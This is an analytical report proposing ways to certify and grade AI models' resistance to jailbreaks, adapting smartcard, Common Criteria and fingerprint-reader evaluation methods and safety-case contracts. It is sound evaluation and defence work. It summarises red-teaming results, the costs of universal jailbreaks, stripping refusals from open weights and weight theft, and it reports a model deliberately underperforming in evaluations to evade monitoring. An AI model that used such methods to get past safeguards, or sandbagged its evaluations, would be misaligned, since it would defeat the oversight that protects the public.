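Patching is also weaker than withdrawing a key. A new key is unrelated to the old one, so the thief has to start again, but a patch can leave similar attacks open. According to Penligent, a security company that summarised OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of testing before release, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the reported jailbreaks, but UK AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. The second jailbreak in a family probably takes less work than the first, so finding the 12 jailbreaks in the example might take far less than 12 times the work of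 finding one.

The provider also has to find out about the attack, and nobody reports a private jailbreak the way a customer reports a missing bank card. An old jailbreak can start working again when the provider releases a new model. OpenAI checks for this by testing GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds.

According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, developers can't patch jailbreaks after publishing a model's weights. An evaluator therefore can't call an attack on such a model "not practical" by assuming the developer will fix the flaw in time.

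### How long experts have needed

Anthropic has published figures on the effort people put into attacking several versions of its classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) describes a test of a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 people, including professors, experienced red teamers and newcomers, of whom an estimated 183 took an active part. Participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for a prize of up to $15,000 per report. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody submitted a jailbreak that got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give.

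The prototype blocked about 44% of ordinary users' traffic, so it was not a usable product. Later versions block far less, and testers found universal jailbreaks for some of them:

| Test | Model | Testers | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, prototype | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 183 active, prizes up to $15,000 | none in about 4,720 hours |
| Cunningham and colleagues, previous generation | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | bounty participants | four, after 27 hours each on average |
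| Cunningham and colleagues, classifier that reads answers together with requests | Claude Opus 4 | bounty participants | one, after 100 hours |
| Cunningham and colleagues, cheap screen and stronger classifier | Claude Opus 4 | bounty participants, prizes up to $35,000 | none, but experts outside the bounty found some |
| Cunningham and colleagues, production system | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | bounty participants, prizes up to $35,000 | none in about 1,736 hours |
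| UK AISI, first system | unnamed | its own experts | one, in 10 minutes |
| UK AISI, second system | unnamed | its own experts | one, in over 7 hours |

The 27-hour average is self-reported and covers only the people who succeeded. If testers of that system worked at the pace of those who attacked the production system, their 695,000 attempts took about 6,100 hours, or roughly 1,500 hours per universal jailbreak. The 1,500-hour figure is a better guide to the total time needed if people are recruited at random until one succeeds. The 27-hour figure describes a person with the right skill and the right idea, and a certificate has to cover that person if they belong to the claimed class.

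The same method gives a weak result for the production system. With no success in 1,736 hours, the true average could be as low as about 580 hours per universal jailbreak (again by the rule of 3/n). The system may be much stronger, but the testers didn't work long enough to show it.

Sharma and colleagues paid testers $95,000 in total, or about $20 per estimated hour. An experienced security consultant could earn far more elsewhere, so the results are better evidence about enthusiasts than about professionals whom a criminal group pays by the hour. However, the testers had help that a real attacker would normally lack. Anthropic told them how the system was built and, for most of the programme, which of their answers had passed, and let them try again.

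In the 2025 test, Anthropic traced one report of an apparent universal jailbreak to a software bug that let the model send up to 128 more tokens after a classifier had flagged the text. The time it takes to find such a bug depends on the surrounding software and has little to do with how good the classifier is, so evaluations have to test the deployed service.

UK AISI tested how well two leading systems, released six months apart, resisted requests about biological misuse, and reports that the second took about 40 times as much expert effort to break. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known weakness in the first system, but the seven hours spent on the second included developing a new jailbreak. In smartcard terms, the ratio compares the effort of repeating a known attack with the effort of finding a new one. If someone had posted the new jailbreak online, an expert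 might also have broken the second system in ten minutes.

UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested, but the time this took varied with the subject of the request. Davies (2025), a UK AISI researcher, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that it took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content, and described open-weight models as 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A developer's claim that its model withstands "five hours of expert attack" is therefore incomplete unless it names the subject of the requests.

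### When AI supplies the skill

Every estimate in expert-hours depends on skill being scarce, and AI models are making it less scarce. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models imitate human red teamers and try to jailbreak other models, across more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. They derived a curve that predicts an attacker's success rate against a given target from the capability gap between them.

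If the curve holds, an unchanged model becomes less resistant whenever someone releases a better attacker. A leading model has some protection while it is ahead of the models attackers can use, but it loses that protection as other models catch up, which matters most for models with published weights.

UK AISI's data seem to point the other way. In a public competition in which people attacked many models, it found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance, with capability explaining less than 10% of the variation. UK AISI thinks the developer's investment in safeguards matters more. The two findings may be compatible. Panfilov and colleagues also found that the best attackers were models that did well on social science questions, which suggests that persuasion was important in their attacks. A more capable target may be harder for a weaker model to persuade but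 no harder for a person with a good technique. Neither result suggests that a developer can rely on capability alone.

Developers already use automated attackers. OpenAI used them to search for universal jailbreaks and extended GPT-5.6's safeguards to cover what it found. In OpenAI's own tests with jailbreaks for hacking requests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The outside experts who broke Anthropic's two-stage classifiers also used automated tools, though Cunningham and colleagues report that the experts still needed substantial effort.

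AI can also supply the ordinary hacking skill that attackers need to steal weights or accounts. In 2025, UK AISI tested models on a *cyber range*, a practice network of computers with nine stages for an attacker to get through. Models increasingly completed the first stage on its own but rarely the second or third. Newer models do much better on other hard tests. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports results on real software and hardware without planted flaws. The success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any "elite" challenges.

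An evaluator who had rated one of those easy challenges as needing a proficient human would have to reconsider that rating after a single change of model. An attacker benefits only with access to a model that will help, so a poorly guarded model can become a tool for attacking a well-guarded one.

### Criticism of the smartcard method

GlobalPlatform, an industry body that writes standards for secure chips and devices, has a group of experts working on how to rate software attacks. In slides from May 2026, *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform*, the group's chair, O'Donoghue (2026), criticises the smartcard method. He argues that evaluators apply it to products it was never meant for because few accepted alternatives exist.

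Some of his objections concern differences between cards and connected devices. Smartcards often share secret keys, so losing one key can compromise a whole class of cards. Many newer devices have unique keys, and an attack on one is a disaster only if the attacker can easily repeat it on others. Attackers reach these devices remotely, so the number of samples they destroy hardly matters. Makers also patch these devices regularly, whereas many smartcards are difficult or impossible to update.

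A hosted AI model resembles both. Its weights are like a shared key, but attackers reach it remotely and the provider can patch it. It would always score zero points for samples, and the patching interval, which matters a great deal, would count only in the judgement of what is "not practical".

O'Donoghue also objects that the method doesn't really consider attacks with several parts. His example combined four flaws in a remote attack on the protected area of a phone's chip. Finding each flaw earns 6 to 8 points when scored separately, which is too few for a rating. Under ENISA's guidance, evaluators should score the complete attack, but that hardly helps. Suppose one expert needs between one and four months to find all four flaws with standard equipment, which earns 11 points, and a proficient attacker repeats the attack within an hour, which earns 4. The total of 15 still earns no rating,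 although O'Donoghue describes successful remote attacks on such chips as rare.

AI developers have the same problem when they combine refusal training, classifiers and account monitoring. An attacker has to get past all of them at once, and the smartcard table reflects this only if finding an attack takes longer or needs more experts.

His slides list "agentic AI" (models that carry out long tasks on their own) as a new topic under the time needed to find a flaw, but give it no points. If an agent also lets a layman do an expert's work, an evaluator who shortens the time but leaves expertise at 5 points overestimates the attack's difficulty. The slides separate general skill in software analysis from experience with a particular type of product, which would help here because an agent might have plenty of general skill but little experience of one company's safeguards.

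### Hours, money and compute

Suppose a model is certified to withstand 100 hours of expert attack. With better tools, one expert may do the same work in a day, and later a novice may be able to direct an agent that does it. More people can then break the model, even though its certificate hasn't changed. UK AISI estimated in 2025 that the length of hacking tasks that models can complete on their own, measured in human expert time, doubles at least every eight months. At that rate, models would be able to complete tasks 16 times longer in under three years, while an EU certificate can last five.

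Money is a better unit because it can cover both people and machines. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, uses it in its leaderboard. FAR.AI built a toolkit that automatically recombines known jailbreak techniques and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. It then estimated what an attacker would have to spend with the toolkit to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. For Grok 4.5, the estimate was $58 for all the areas tested and $24 for hacking alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

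On RAND's scale, an amateur with $1,000 could break Grok 4.5, while breaking either of the two strongest models would cost more than a professional opportunist's $10,000 budget. But these prices assume a low-effort attacker who already has the toolkit. FAR.AI found that jailbreaking expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models, so a skilled attacker might find a cheaper method than the one priced at $14,000.

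To compare human and automated attacks, an evaluator can add up the cost of labour, model use and accounts. If an expert costs $150 an hour, an attack that takes 100 hours costs $15,000. If an agent can do the same work with a billion tokens at $3 per million, and the expert supervises it for five hours, the attack costs $3,750. An attacker class limited to $10,000 would now include this attack, which was previously too expensive. A rating in expert hours would have to be redefined to show the change.

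Prices change as well, so a rating in dollars needs a date. For smartcard evaluations, ENISA sorts equipment by purchase price, with limits at €10,000 and €200,000, and expects to update its tables as computing power grows and tools get cheaper. Measuring attacks in compute would avoid the effect of falling prices, but those ratings could also become outdated, because a better attacker model may need far less compute to find the same jailbreak.

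A more durable definition would name the budget, the date and the models available to the attacker, for example "up to $10,000 at October 2026 prices, using any model publicly available at that time". Evaluators should also record the hours worked at each skill level, the number of queries and tokens, and the attacker model, so that another evaluator can recalculate the price of the attack a year later without repeating the test. Recalculating won't reveal attacks that only a newer model can find, so the developer also has to test again whenever a clearly stronger attacker model appears.

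## Combining the factors into one grade for an AI model

Measuring the queries, access, training, time, skill and compute that an attack needs gives an evaluator six separate results, but a buyer comparing two models would like one grade. Common Criteria assigns points to its factors and adds them up. An evaluator could do the same for AI models, but some of these factors can't sensibly be added together.

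### An illustrative table

The levels and points below are invented for illustration. No standards body has adopted them, and nobody has checked them against real attacks. As in Common Criteria, more points mean a harder attack.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Query budget, on a model that someone else runs | up to 100 attempts 0; up to 10,000: 2; up to 1 million: 5; more: 8 |
| Observation | chat replies, or anything the developer has published 0; API with control of settings 1; output probabilities 2; secret details of the safeguards 5; secret weights 11 |
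| Fine-tuning rights | none, or training a copy of a published model 0; training through a provider's service 1; training a copy of a secret model 3 |
| Time | up to a day 0; a week 1; a month 3; six months 6; longer 9 |
| Skill | layman 0; proficient 2; expert 5; experts in several fields 7 |
| Compute, at October 2026 prices | up to $100: 0; up to $10,000: 2; up to $1 million: 5; more: 8 |

These points cover only the work of finding an attack. Repeating it would need its own column, as it does for smartcards.

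The query row needs a convention for how many attempts to count, because an attack that relies on chance may work on the first attempt or the millionth. PSA Certified (2024), a scheme for certifying the security of chips in connected devices, uses the time that gives the attacker an even chance of success. If each attempt on a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of working, the attacker needs about 69,000 attempts for an even chance, which scores 5, but only about 1,000 for a 1% chance, which scores 2. The lower score is safer when there are many attackers, since at least one of a hundred people with a 1% chance each will probably succeed.

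### Scoring three attacks

One example of an attack is UK AISI's automated search against a hosted model's classifiers, which took about 660,000 queries, months of work and $330. In a second example, a proficient programmer spends an afternoon training the refusals out of a published model. In a third, an employee waits three weeks for a chance to copy a secret model's weights, then trains the refusals out of the copy.

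| Factor | Automated search | Training a published model | Theft, then training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query budget | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Observation | 1 | 0 | 11 |
| Fine-tuning rights | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Time | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Skill | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Compute | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 19 | 2 | 19 |

The search and the theft have the same total, but the attackers are very different. A strict query limit would probably have stopped the search but does nothing against theft, while stricter control of staff access would stop the employee but not the search. A buyer who knew only that the model was certified to resist attacks worth up to 18 points couldn't tell which of these two attackers to worry about.

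The query factor is irrelevant when attackers can fine-tune their own copy of a model, because they can make a million attempts in private. The query row therefore covers only attempts on a model that someone else runs. If evaluators counted every attempt, a million questions to a downloaded model would raise the attack's score from 2 to 7, although nobody could have refused any of them.

The sum also counts some things twice. The thief gets 11 points for the weights and 3 for training them, but anyone who holds the weights can train them. The search gets 5 points for its queries and 2 for the money spent on them. Without the duplicates, the two no longer tie, and the search scores 17 and the thief 16. The table also has no row for accounts, although an attacker subject to bans may need many.

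Secret information raises another problem, because attackers can sometimes work it out for themselves. In *Addendum to CEM*, Bergé, Furgel and colleagues (2015) adapted the Common Criteria method to separation kernels, which keep programs on one computer isolated from each other. If evaluators rate an attack as needing critical information, Bergé and colleagues want them to explain why time and expertise couldn't replace it. An attacker may be able to estimate the threshold of an AI model's classifier by sending queries. The 5 points for secret details are justified only if this would be at least as hard as obtaining the details themselves.

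### Sum, vector or partial order

An evaluator can keep the points as a vector, as IEC 62443 does for its seven requirements, instead of adding them. With the factors in the same order as in the table, the vector is (5,1,0,6,5,2) for the search, (0,0,0,0,2,0) for training a published model and (0,11,3,3,2,0) for the theft.

An attacker class then sets a limit for each factor, and an attack belongs to the class if it stays within all six. For example, the class (5,2,0,6,5,2) covers an expert with six months, $10,000, a million queries and output probabilities but no right to train the model. It includes the search and excludes the theft, which needs 11 points of observation. A limit of 19 on the sum of the factors would include both.

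The drawback is that the levels in the table combine into 4 × 5 × 3 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 4,800 classes, far more than anyone could test or a buyer could use.

Comparing vectors factor by factor gives a *partial order*, in which some pairs can't be ranked. One attack ranks above another if it needs at least as much of every factor and more of at least one. The search and the theft both rank above training a published model, so any class that includes either of them also includes that easier attack. Neither the search nor the theft ranks above the other.

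This comparison still misses the connections between factors. For example, one class of attackers might hold the weights but have no access to the hosted service, while another can send the service a million queries but has never seen the weights. Neither class ranks above the other when the factors are compared one by one. But if we are grading whether the model itself will refuse, the first class should rank higher, because it can do everything the second can. It shouldn't rank higher if we are grading whether the hosted service will block a request, because those attackers may never have seen the service's classifiers.

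A better rule than adding points is to rank class P above class Q if an attacker in P can do everything to the target that an attacker in Q can. Evaluators would have to name the target and justify each ranking, which takes more work but avoids false comparisons.

A certifier could also combine the three methods. Time, skill and compute can partly substitute for one another, since a paid expert or an automated agent can often do the same job. Access mostly can't be substituted, because a chat user can't gain the right to change the weights by spending more time. A certifier could therefore define a few access classes, such as chat users, API customers, fine-tuning customers and holders of the weights, and add up points only within each. If the attacks above were the lowest-scoring ones known against one model, its certificate would list 18 points for API customers (5 for queries, 6 for time,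 5 for skill and 2 for compute) and 2 points for anyone who holds the weights. A buyer could use this certificate, although it doesn't give a single grade.

### Why the cheapest attack sets the grade

Attackers choose which attack to use, so a model's grade within an access class depends on the lowest score among the attacks that work. Averaging the scores would hide the attack they are most likely to choose.

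PSA Certified applies this rule to chips. A chip has to resist every attack rated up to 15 points at Level 2, up to 20 at Level 3 and up to 24 at Level 4. It fails if any attack in that range succeeds, even if it resists some harder ones. Laboratories rate the path with the lowest attack potential, though they may test a quicker path in its place. They must also test any attack rated just above the threshold, which gives some protection against ratings inflated to put an attack out of range.

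Making a model with published weights a thousand times harder to jailbreak with prompts doesn't improve its grade if an afternoon of training still removes its refusals. The same work on a hosted model could improve its grade against API customers, who can't remove the refusals that way.

PSA Certified warns that summing the scores of combined attacks overstates their difficulty. Suppose an attacker needs two techniques that each take two days to develop. Each would score 2 points for time on its own. Together they take four days, which is still under a week, so the combined attack also scores 2 points for time rather than 4. Likewise, summing the scores for beating refusal training and a classifier overstates the difficulty of a jailbreak that has to beat both.

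It also matters how widely an attack can be reused once someone has found it. PSA Certified scores an attack that disturbs a chip while it starts up, so that the chip accepts unauthorised software. An expert needs up to a month and specialised equipment to find the attack, which scores 11 points. The total is 13 if the attack exposes a secret that all the chips share, because a layman can then exploit the rest within an hour, but it rises to 20 if the attacker has to repeat the disturbance on every chip. A universal jailbreak is more like the shared secret, because it works on every customer's copy of the service.

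PSA Certified also gives no points for breaking into the ordinary software around a chip's protected area. It assumes that such a large body of complex code contains an exploitable flaw, and scores only the attack on the protected area. Evaluators of hosted models could treat refusal training the same way, by assuming the attacker can defeat it and scoring only the classifiers and account checks. Some models would get too low a grade, but the grade would no longer depend on refusal training, which is the hardest part of the system to analyse.

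### Points differ between fields

Each field that borrowed the Common Criteria table has changed it. Under the general Common Criteria rules, an attack that scores 20 requires High attack potential. The same score requires only Enhanced-Basic potential in Common Criteria's *Characterizing Attacks to Fingerprint Verification Mechanisms* (2011), where evaluators add separate scores for finding and repeating an attack and the bands start higher. At PSA Certified, a Level 3 chip must resist attacks that score up to 20. The points for each factor also vary. An attack that takes an expert to find gets 5 points for that at PSA Certified and 2 in Bergé and colleagues' table.

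Such tables can still be useful, since each one only has to sort attacks sensibly within its own field. But an AI developer couldn't claim that its model is as secure as a Level 3 chip just because both scored 20.

The rules for time would need the most revision. PSA Certified assumes that people work eight hours a day and that scripts run around the clock. Bergé and colleagues divide unattended running time by three, so 24 hours of it count as one eight-hour working day. Neither rule suits an attacker who could run a hundred AI agents at once and finish three months' work in a day.

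### Fingerprint readers as a precedent

A fingerprint reader is probably the certified product most similar to a model with safeguards. It scores how closely a finger matches a stored record and accepts the finger if the score is above a threshold. Like a classifier on a chat service, it makes mistakes in both directions. It sometimes accepts an impostor, even one who only presents their own finger, and sometimes rejects the right person.

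Raising the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Under Common Criteria's fingerprint guidance, the manufacturer and evaluator should therefore fix the *operating point*, the threshold setting under evaluation, before anyone rates attacks. AI certificates need the same rule. Anthropic's early prototype blocked far too much ordinary traffic, so a grade for it wouldn't apply to the less strict versions that customers use.

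The guidance measures an attack by its *success rate*, the share of accounts it breaks, and its *efficiency*, the average number of attempts per broken account. In the guidance's example, an attacker with fake fingers breaks nine of ten accounts, four in three attempts each and five in two. The success rate is 90% and the efficiency is 22/9, or about 2.4 attempts. For a language model, harmful requests could take the place of accounts.

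However, a low attack success rate doesn't guarantee that the reader passes. If the evaluator can make one "golden fake" that opens a few accounts almost on the first attempt, the reader fails that part of the evaluation, even if it resists fakes made from every other material.

ISO/IEC (2024), a standard for testing the detection of fake fingers, faces and other biometric traits, uses the two kinds of evidence in sequence. The evaluator first checks the error rate, for example with a standard set of fakes. If the product passes, the evaluator carries out a vulnerability assessment, trying to build something that defeats the product without exceeding the attack potential of the evaluation. A product with a low error rate can still fail this assessment.

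An evaluator can search for a working fake in two phases, first trying many fakes, then more thoroughly testing each one that gets through and trying to improve it. Under the strictest version, a fake succeeds if it gets through at least twice. This takes far less testing than showing that a rare failure almost never happens.

ISO/IEC's *Information security — Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (2020) also applies the error rate to one *species* of fake at a time, meaning all the fakes made with the same recipe. Averaging across species could hide one that works well. If one jailbreak technique succeeds 80% of the time and 49 others never do, the average is 1.6%, but an attacker would use the one that works.

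AI evaluators could adopt this approach almost unchanged. They would set a maximum error rate for each known jailbreak technique, then have skilled people search for jailbreaks within a stated budget. The comparison is weaker in two respects. Deciding whether a model's answer is harmful takes judgment, while whether a biometric reader accepted the wrong person is a matter of fact. A model may also face hundreds of thousands of attempts, while a reader may allow only three before rejecting someone.

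### Attacks that nobody has listed

The main obstacle to grading models in this way is coverage. Common Criteria evaluators score the attack scenarios they can think of, but nobody can list all the inputs to a language model. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible messages of 100 tokens. Testers who make 700,000 attempts cover almost none of them, and the failure of one message is weak evidence that a differently worded one would fail.

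The lowest-scoring attack that evaluators find therefore puts only an upper limit on the grade. If it scores 19, the lowest-scoring attack that exists may score 19 or 3, and further searching can only lower the figure. Experience with neural networks gives little reassurance that no easier attack exists. In 2020, Berghoff and colleagues concluded that adaptive attackers might get around any single published defence designed for AI, and recommended combining several measures.

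Fingerprint evaluators face a smaller version of this problem. Some people's fingerprints naturally match other people's records unusually often, so these people could defeat a certified reader without any skill. ISO/IEC leaves them out of its tests for fakes, partly because they are so hard to find, and notes that evaluators may come across them by accident while measuring ordinary error rates.

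Security certification has never depended on a complete list of attacks. Like AI evaluators, smartcard evaluators have limited time, and they work from a shared catalogue of attacks that experts keep updating. PSA Certified describes its list as examples only and lets the laboratory choose the attacks most likely to succeed. Under Common Criteria, the fingerprint list is a minimum set, and evaluators are expected to check it against newer work. A certificate means that competent people, using the known methods and their own ideas for a limited time, found no attack below a certain score. AI evaluators could make the same claim if they shared a catalogue of jailbreak techniques and kept it current.

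This answers the demand for completeness well, but the evidence is still weaker for AI models than for smartcards. A catalogue of attacks is useful to the extent that next year's attacks resemble this year's. Smartcard attackers mostly work through a few physical channels, such as power use, timing and laser light, and evaluators have studied these for decades. Jailbreak techniques are newer, depend on language rather than physics and change with each generation of models. UK AISI has broken every system it has tested, so if evaluators find no universal jailbreak within a few weeks, it is more likely that they needed more time than that the model is secure.

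The 2022 European standard *Fixed-time cybersecurity evaluation methodology for ICT products* says that a fixed-time scheme is unlikely to be able to address attackers with Moderate or High potential, because evaluators would probably need detailed documentation to match them. Documentation may help less with a language model, because its developers can't fully explain its behaviour. Certifiers of AI models should probably start with claims about weak attackers and extend them to stronger ones only after the early certificates have held up.

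Evaluators can also estimate how many attacks they have missed. Suppose two teams work separately on the same model, each finds ten kinds of attack, and five are the same. The capture-recapture method, which biologists use to estimate fish populations, puts the total at about 10 × 10 / 5 = 20. The teams have found 15, so about five remain. The method assumes that every attack is equally easy to find, but in practice both teams will tend to find the easy ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. A small overlap would still be a clear sign that the catalogue is far from complete.

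## Attacker classes as assumptions in a safety case

A certificate might give a model one grade for attacks by API customers and another for attacks by people who hold its weights. To rely on either grade, a buyer has to know which kind of attacker the model will face. A safety case should list what the buyer is assuming about attackers as conditions, each of which needs someone responsible for it and some evidence that it holds. An assume-guarantee contract is a convenient way to write these conditions down.

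### One contract in full

Suppose a developer hosts a model behind classifiers and makes this promise to *deployers*, the companies that build products on the model:

> If a novice makes at most 1,000 attempts a month, has no access to the weights and cannot fine-tune the model, the chance that they obtain the listed harmful help in that month is at most 1%.

The developer has to define "the listed harmful help" clearly enough that two graders would agree on it, and could borrow Cunningham and colleagues' test for a high-risk jailbreak. Showing that the 1% figure holds would take about 300,000 failed independent attempts.

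| Condition | Who has to make it true | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| At most 1,000 attempts a month per person | The developer caps accounts, cloud hosts report their own counts, and deployers give each user a separate login | Logs combined across platforms; a hired team's record of what extra accounts cost |
| No access to the weights | The developer and every cloud host that stores a copy | Break-in tests by a team stronger than the attackers in question |
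| No fine-tuning | The developer and the hosts, by switching the service off for these accounts | Records of settings; a failed try at starting a training job from an ordinary account |
| The same safeguards as in the test | The developer, and any deployer that adds documents or tools | Version records; a repeat of the test through the deployer's product |
| The attacker is a novice | Nobody | An estimate of who will attack |

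The fourth condition is implicit in the promise, and the fifth is the bounded-adversary assumption. Identity checks may deter some skilled people, but no company in the chain can ensure that only novices attack.

If a condition fails, the promise no longer applies to that attacker, although the safeguards may still stop them.

Even when every condition holds, the contract doesn't determine the level of risk. If 500 novices each try for a month with a 1% chance of success, about five will succeed on average. A single novice who keeps trying for a year has about an 11% chance, if each month brings an independent 1% chance. Estimating risk therefore also requires estimating how many people will try, how long they will persist and how much harm a success would do.

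### From hours of evasion to a level of risk

Clymer and colleagues show how a hypothetical developer could make those estimates. The developer's top claim is that its assistant does not raise expected harm, such as deaths per year, above a threshold T.

The evidence starts with curves showing how many harmful requests the red team gets answered as it spends more hours. The developer then adds hours to account for the bans a real attacker would have received. The test conditions favor the attacker. Red team members can tackle the requests in any order and see the score of each answer they submit, and the developer drops contractors who do much worse than the rest.

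The curves give E(r), the time a novice needs to get r requests past the safeguards. Experts then estimate:

- how many *misuse attempts* happen in a year, where an attempt means more than two weeks' work by one novice
- how long novices are prepared to keep going, called the *willingness-to-pay distribution* because they pay in time
- how likely an attempt of a given length is to succeed, both without the assistant and with a version that refuses nothing
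- how much damage a success would do
- how many requests a day, Q, a novice would make to the version that refuses nothing

In this model, safeguards work as a delay. If r requests would take r/Q days with the unrestricted version, they take r/Q + E(r) days with safeguards, and the novice then has the same chance of success at the later date. Expected harm is the number of attempts, times the damage per success, times the chance of success averaged over how long novices persist. The *uplift* is this figure minus the same figure for a world without the assistant. (The printed formula for that world uses the success curve for the unrestricted assistant. This is presumably a slip, because the uplift could then never be positive.)

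In the invented example below, 100 novices make an attempt each year, and getting past the safeguards takes two months for every month of useful help. A novice with three months therefore makes as much progress as they would in one month without safeguards.

| Time the novice will spend | Attempts a year | Chance of success, no assistant | Assistant without safeguards | Assistant with safeguards |
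|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 60 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
| Three months | 30 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| A year | 10 | 1% | 5% | 1.5% |
| Expected successes a year | | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.18 |

The assistant adds 0.73 successes a year without safeguards and 0.05 with them. All of that 0.05 comes from the ten most patient novices, and a developer probably knows very little about them. If 20 novices rather than ten persisted for a year, that uplift would double. Clymer and colleagues describe their model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters, but think it is generally more helpful than no model. That seems right if the developer also reports how much the estimate changes when the parameters change.

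The developer keeps testing after release. If the estimate is heading above T, the developer has one month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. The month is an arbitrary placeholder for however long a developer needs. To check that a month was short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that makes the safeguards useless overnight. With their example parameters, the risk took three months to cross T, because novices still needed time to use the help.

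The developer therefore has about two months to notice the jailbreak, since the one-month limit starts only once the developer identifies it. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change the number of attempts, although a well-publicised one could attract people who wouldn't otherwise have tried. If someone could cause large-scale harm after a few days' help, a month is far too long, and Clymer and colleagues leave that case open.

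### Where the case limits the attacker

The word "novice" appears mainly in the definitions, but several of the claims depend on it:

| Claim in the case | Limit it places on attackers | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|
| Only one route to harm matters | Experts and organised groups gain too little to count | Experts' reading of tests of the model's dangerous capabilities |
| The red team is good enough | Novices are less skilled than the testers on average, with no better resources | Testers' credentials, pay and access |
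| The tested safeguards stand in for the real ones | A novice can't benefit from more than three answers a day | Expert judgement |
| The cost of bans is a cautious estimate | Illegal ways of getting accounts are not much cheaper than experts think | A second red team, adjusted by experts |
| The uplift estimate is cautious | Not many more novices try, or persist for longer, than experts think | Expert judgement |
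| The safeguards stay in place | Nobody outside the company is likely to be willing and able to remove them | Stated without a test |

The safety case depends most on its first claim. In their summary, Clymer and colleagues say that the assistant could pose risk in the class only by helping novices along one route. In the full version, they name the route but leave out the novices, so a reader could accept the claim without noticing that it excludes everyone more capable. The evidence for the claim is also indirect. A capability test can show that a model knows less than an expert, which suggests that experts would gain little, but it can't show who will use the model.

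In the evaluation, the developer patches a jailbreak after three successful requests or 24 hours, whichever comes first, but in deployment it patches only every 24 hours. The tested system is therefore harder to misuse than the real one, unless a novice has no use for a fourth answer that day. A novice who asks everything in one afternoon and saves the answers would do better against the real service than the red team did in the test.

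The last claim concerns thieves rather than customers, because stolen weights come without the provider's safeguards. Evidence for it would have to come from security tests like those RAND recommends.

The case needs the model to behave in the evaluation as it does in deployment, and that claim has become harder to support. Part of the evidence is that language models didn't seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. But OpenAI reported in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that, when testers pushed the model to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection. Clymer and colleagues also argue that a model is unlikely to have goals that favour helping novices cause mass harm. That argument still stands, but a developer writing a case now would need newer evidence that the model can't reliably fake good behaviour.

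### Joining two contracts

Two contracts are compatible if one party's promise is at least as strict as the other's assumption. The developer in the example assumes at most 1,000 attempts per person per month. Suppose a company sells hospitals a note-taking tool built on the model. It gives each of 2,000 nurses a login tied to the hospital's staff records, caps each nurse at 300 messages a month, and sends every message to the developer with a label that identifies the nurse without naming them. The company's promise of at most 300 messages satisfies the developer's assumption of at most 1,000 attempts, and the developer can still use the labels to count flags for each person.

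The joined contract adds the assumption that nurses don't share logins, which the hospital is in the best position to check. A nurse may also have a private account with its own 1,000 attempts, making 1,300 in total. If every attempt has the same chance of success, that raises the bound from 1% to about 1.3%. The developer can avoid this by testing against a larger budget than any single channel allows.

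Suppose a reseller buys one business account with a million attempts a month and shares it among 5,000 users. One user could make most of the attempts, even though the average of 200 each makes the total look unremarkable. At the rate that gives a 1% chance of success in 1,000 attempts, at least one of a million attempts would almost certainly succeed. The developer can't tell which user caused a flag, so it can't ban only the attacker.

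This arrangement is common among *relays*, services that pass users' requests on to model providers. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) notes that a relay's operator may keep sole control of the account with the provider. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) defines a "shadow API" partly as one that runs on the intermediary's credentials and gets around regional restrictions. Many users of shadow APIs are probably harmless, since the study attributes demand partly to researchers and students who live in a region without access or can't afford the official price.

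A relay can also break the condition that users face the tested safeguards, because it decides where to send each request and could alter the instructions. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) tested relays' answers, tool permissions and billing in two rounds. Six services were flagged both times, but 7 of 35 relay-model pairs gained or lost a flag between rounds. A deployer that checks a relay once therefore can't rely on the result for long.

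A developer can repair the contract with a cooperative reseller by requiring separate logins and a label for each user and then auditing them. It can also forbid pooling in its terms of service, which gives it grounds to close an account but is hardly evidence that nobody is pooling.

### When a component's results expire

Common Criteria evaluators already deal with this kind of joining when one company puts its software on another's certified chip. They call the chip the *base component*, the software the *dependent component* and the result a *composite product*. According to ENISA's *Composite product evaluation for smart cards and similar devices* (2025), the aim is to put one or several applications on an already certified platform with less evaluation effort and little loss of confidence.

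Under Common Criteria, the evaluator of the composite product can reuse the chip's vulnerability results if they are up to date and the product passes checks on its security target, design, delivery and functional tests. The evaluator still has to attack the product as a whole. If joining the parts creates a new weakness in the chip, either one of those checks should have failed or the chip's report didn't cover something the product needs. The certification body can then require a new assessment of the chip.

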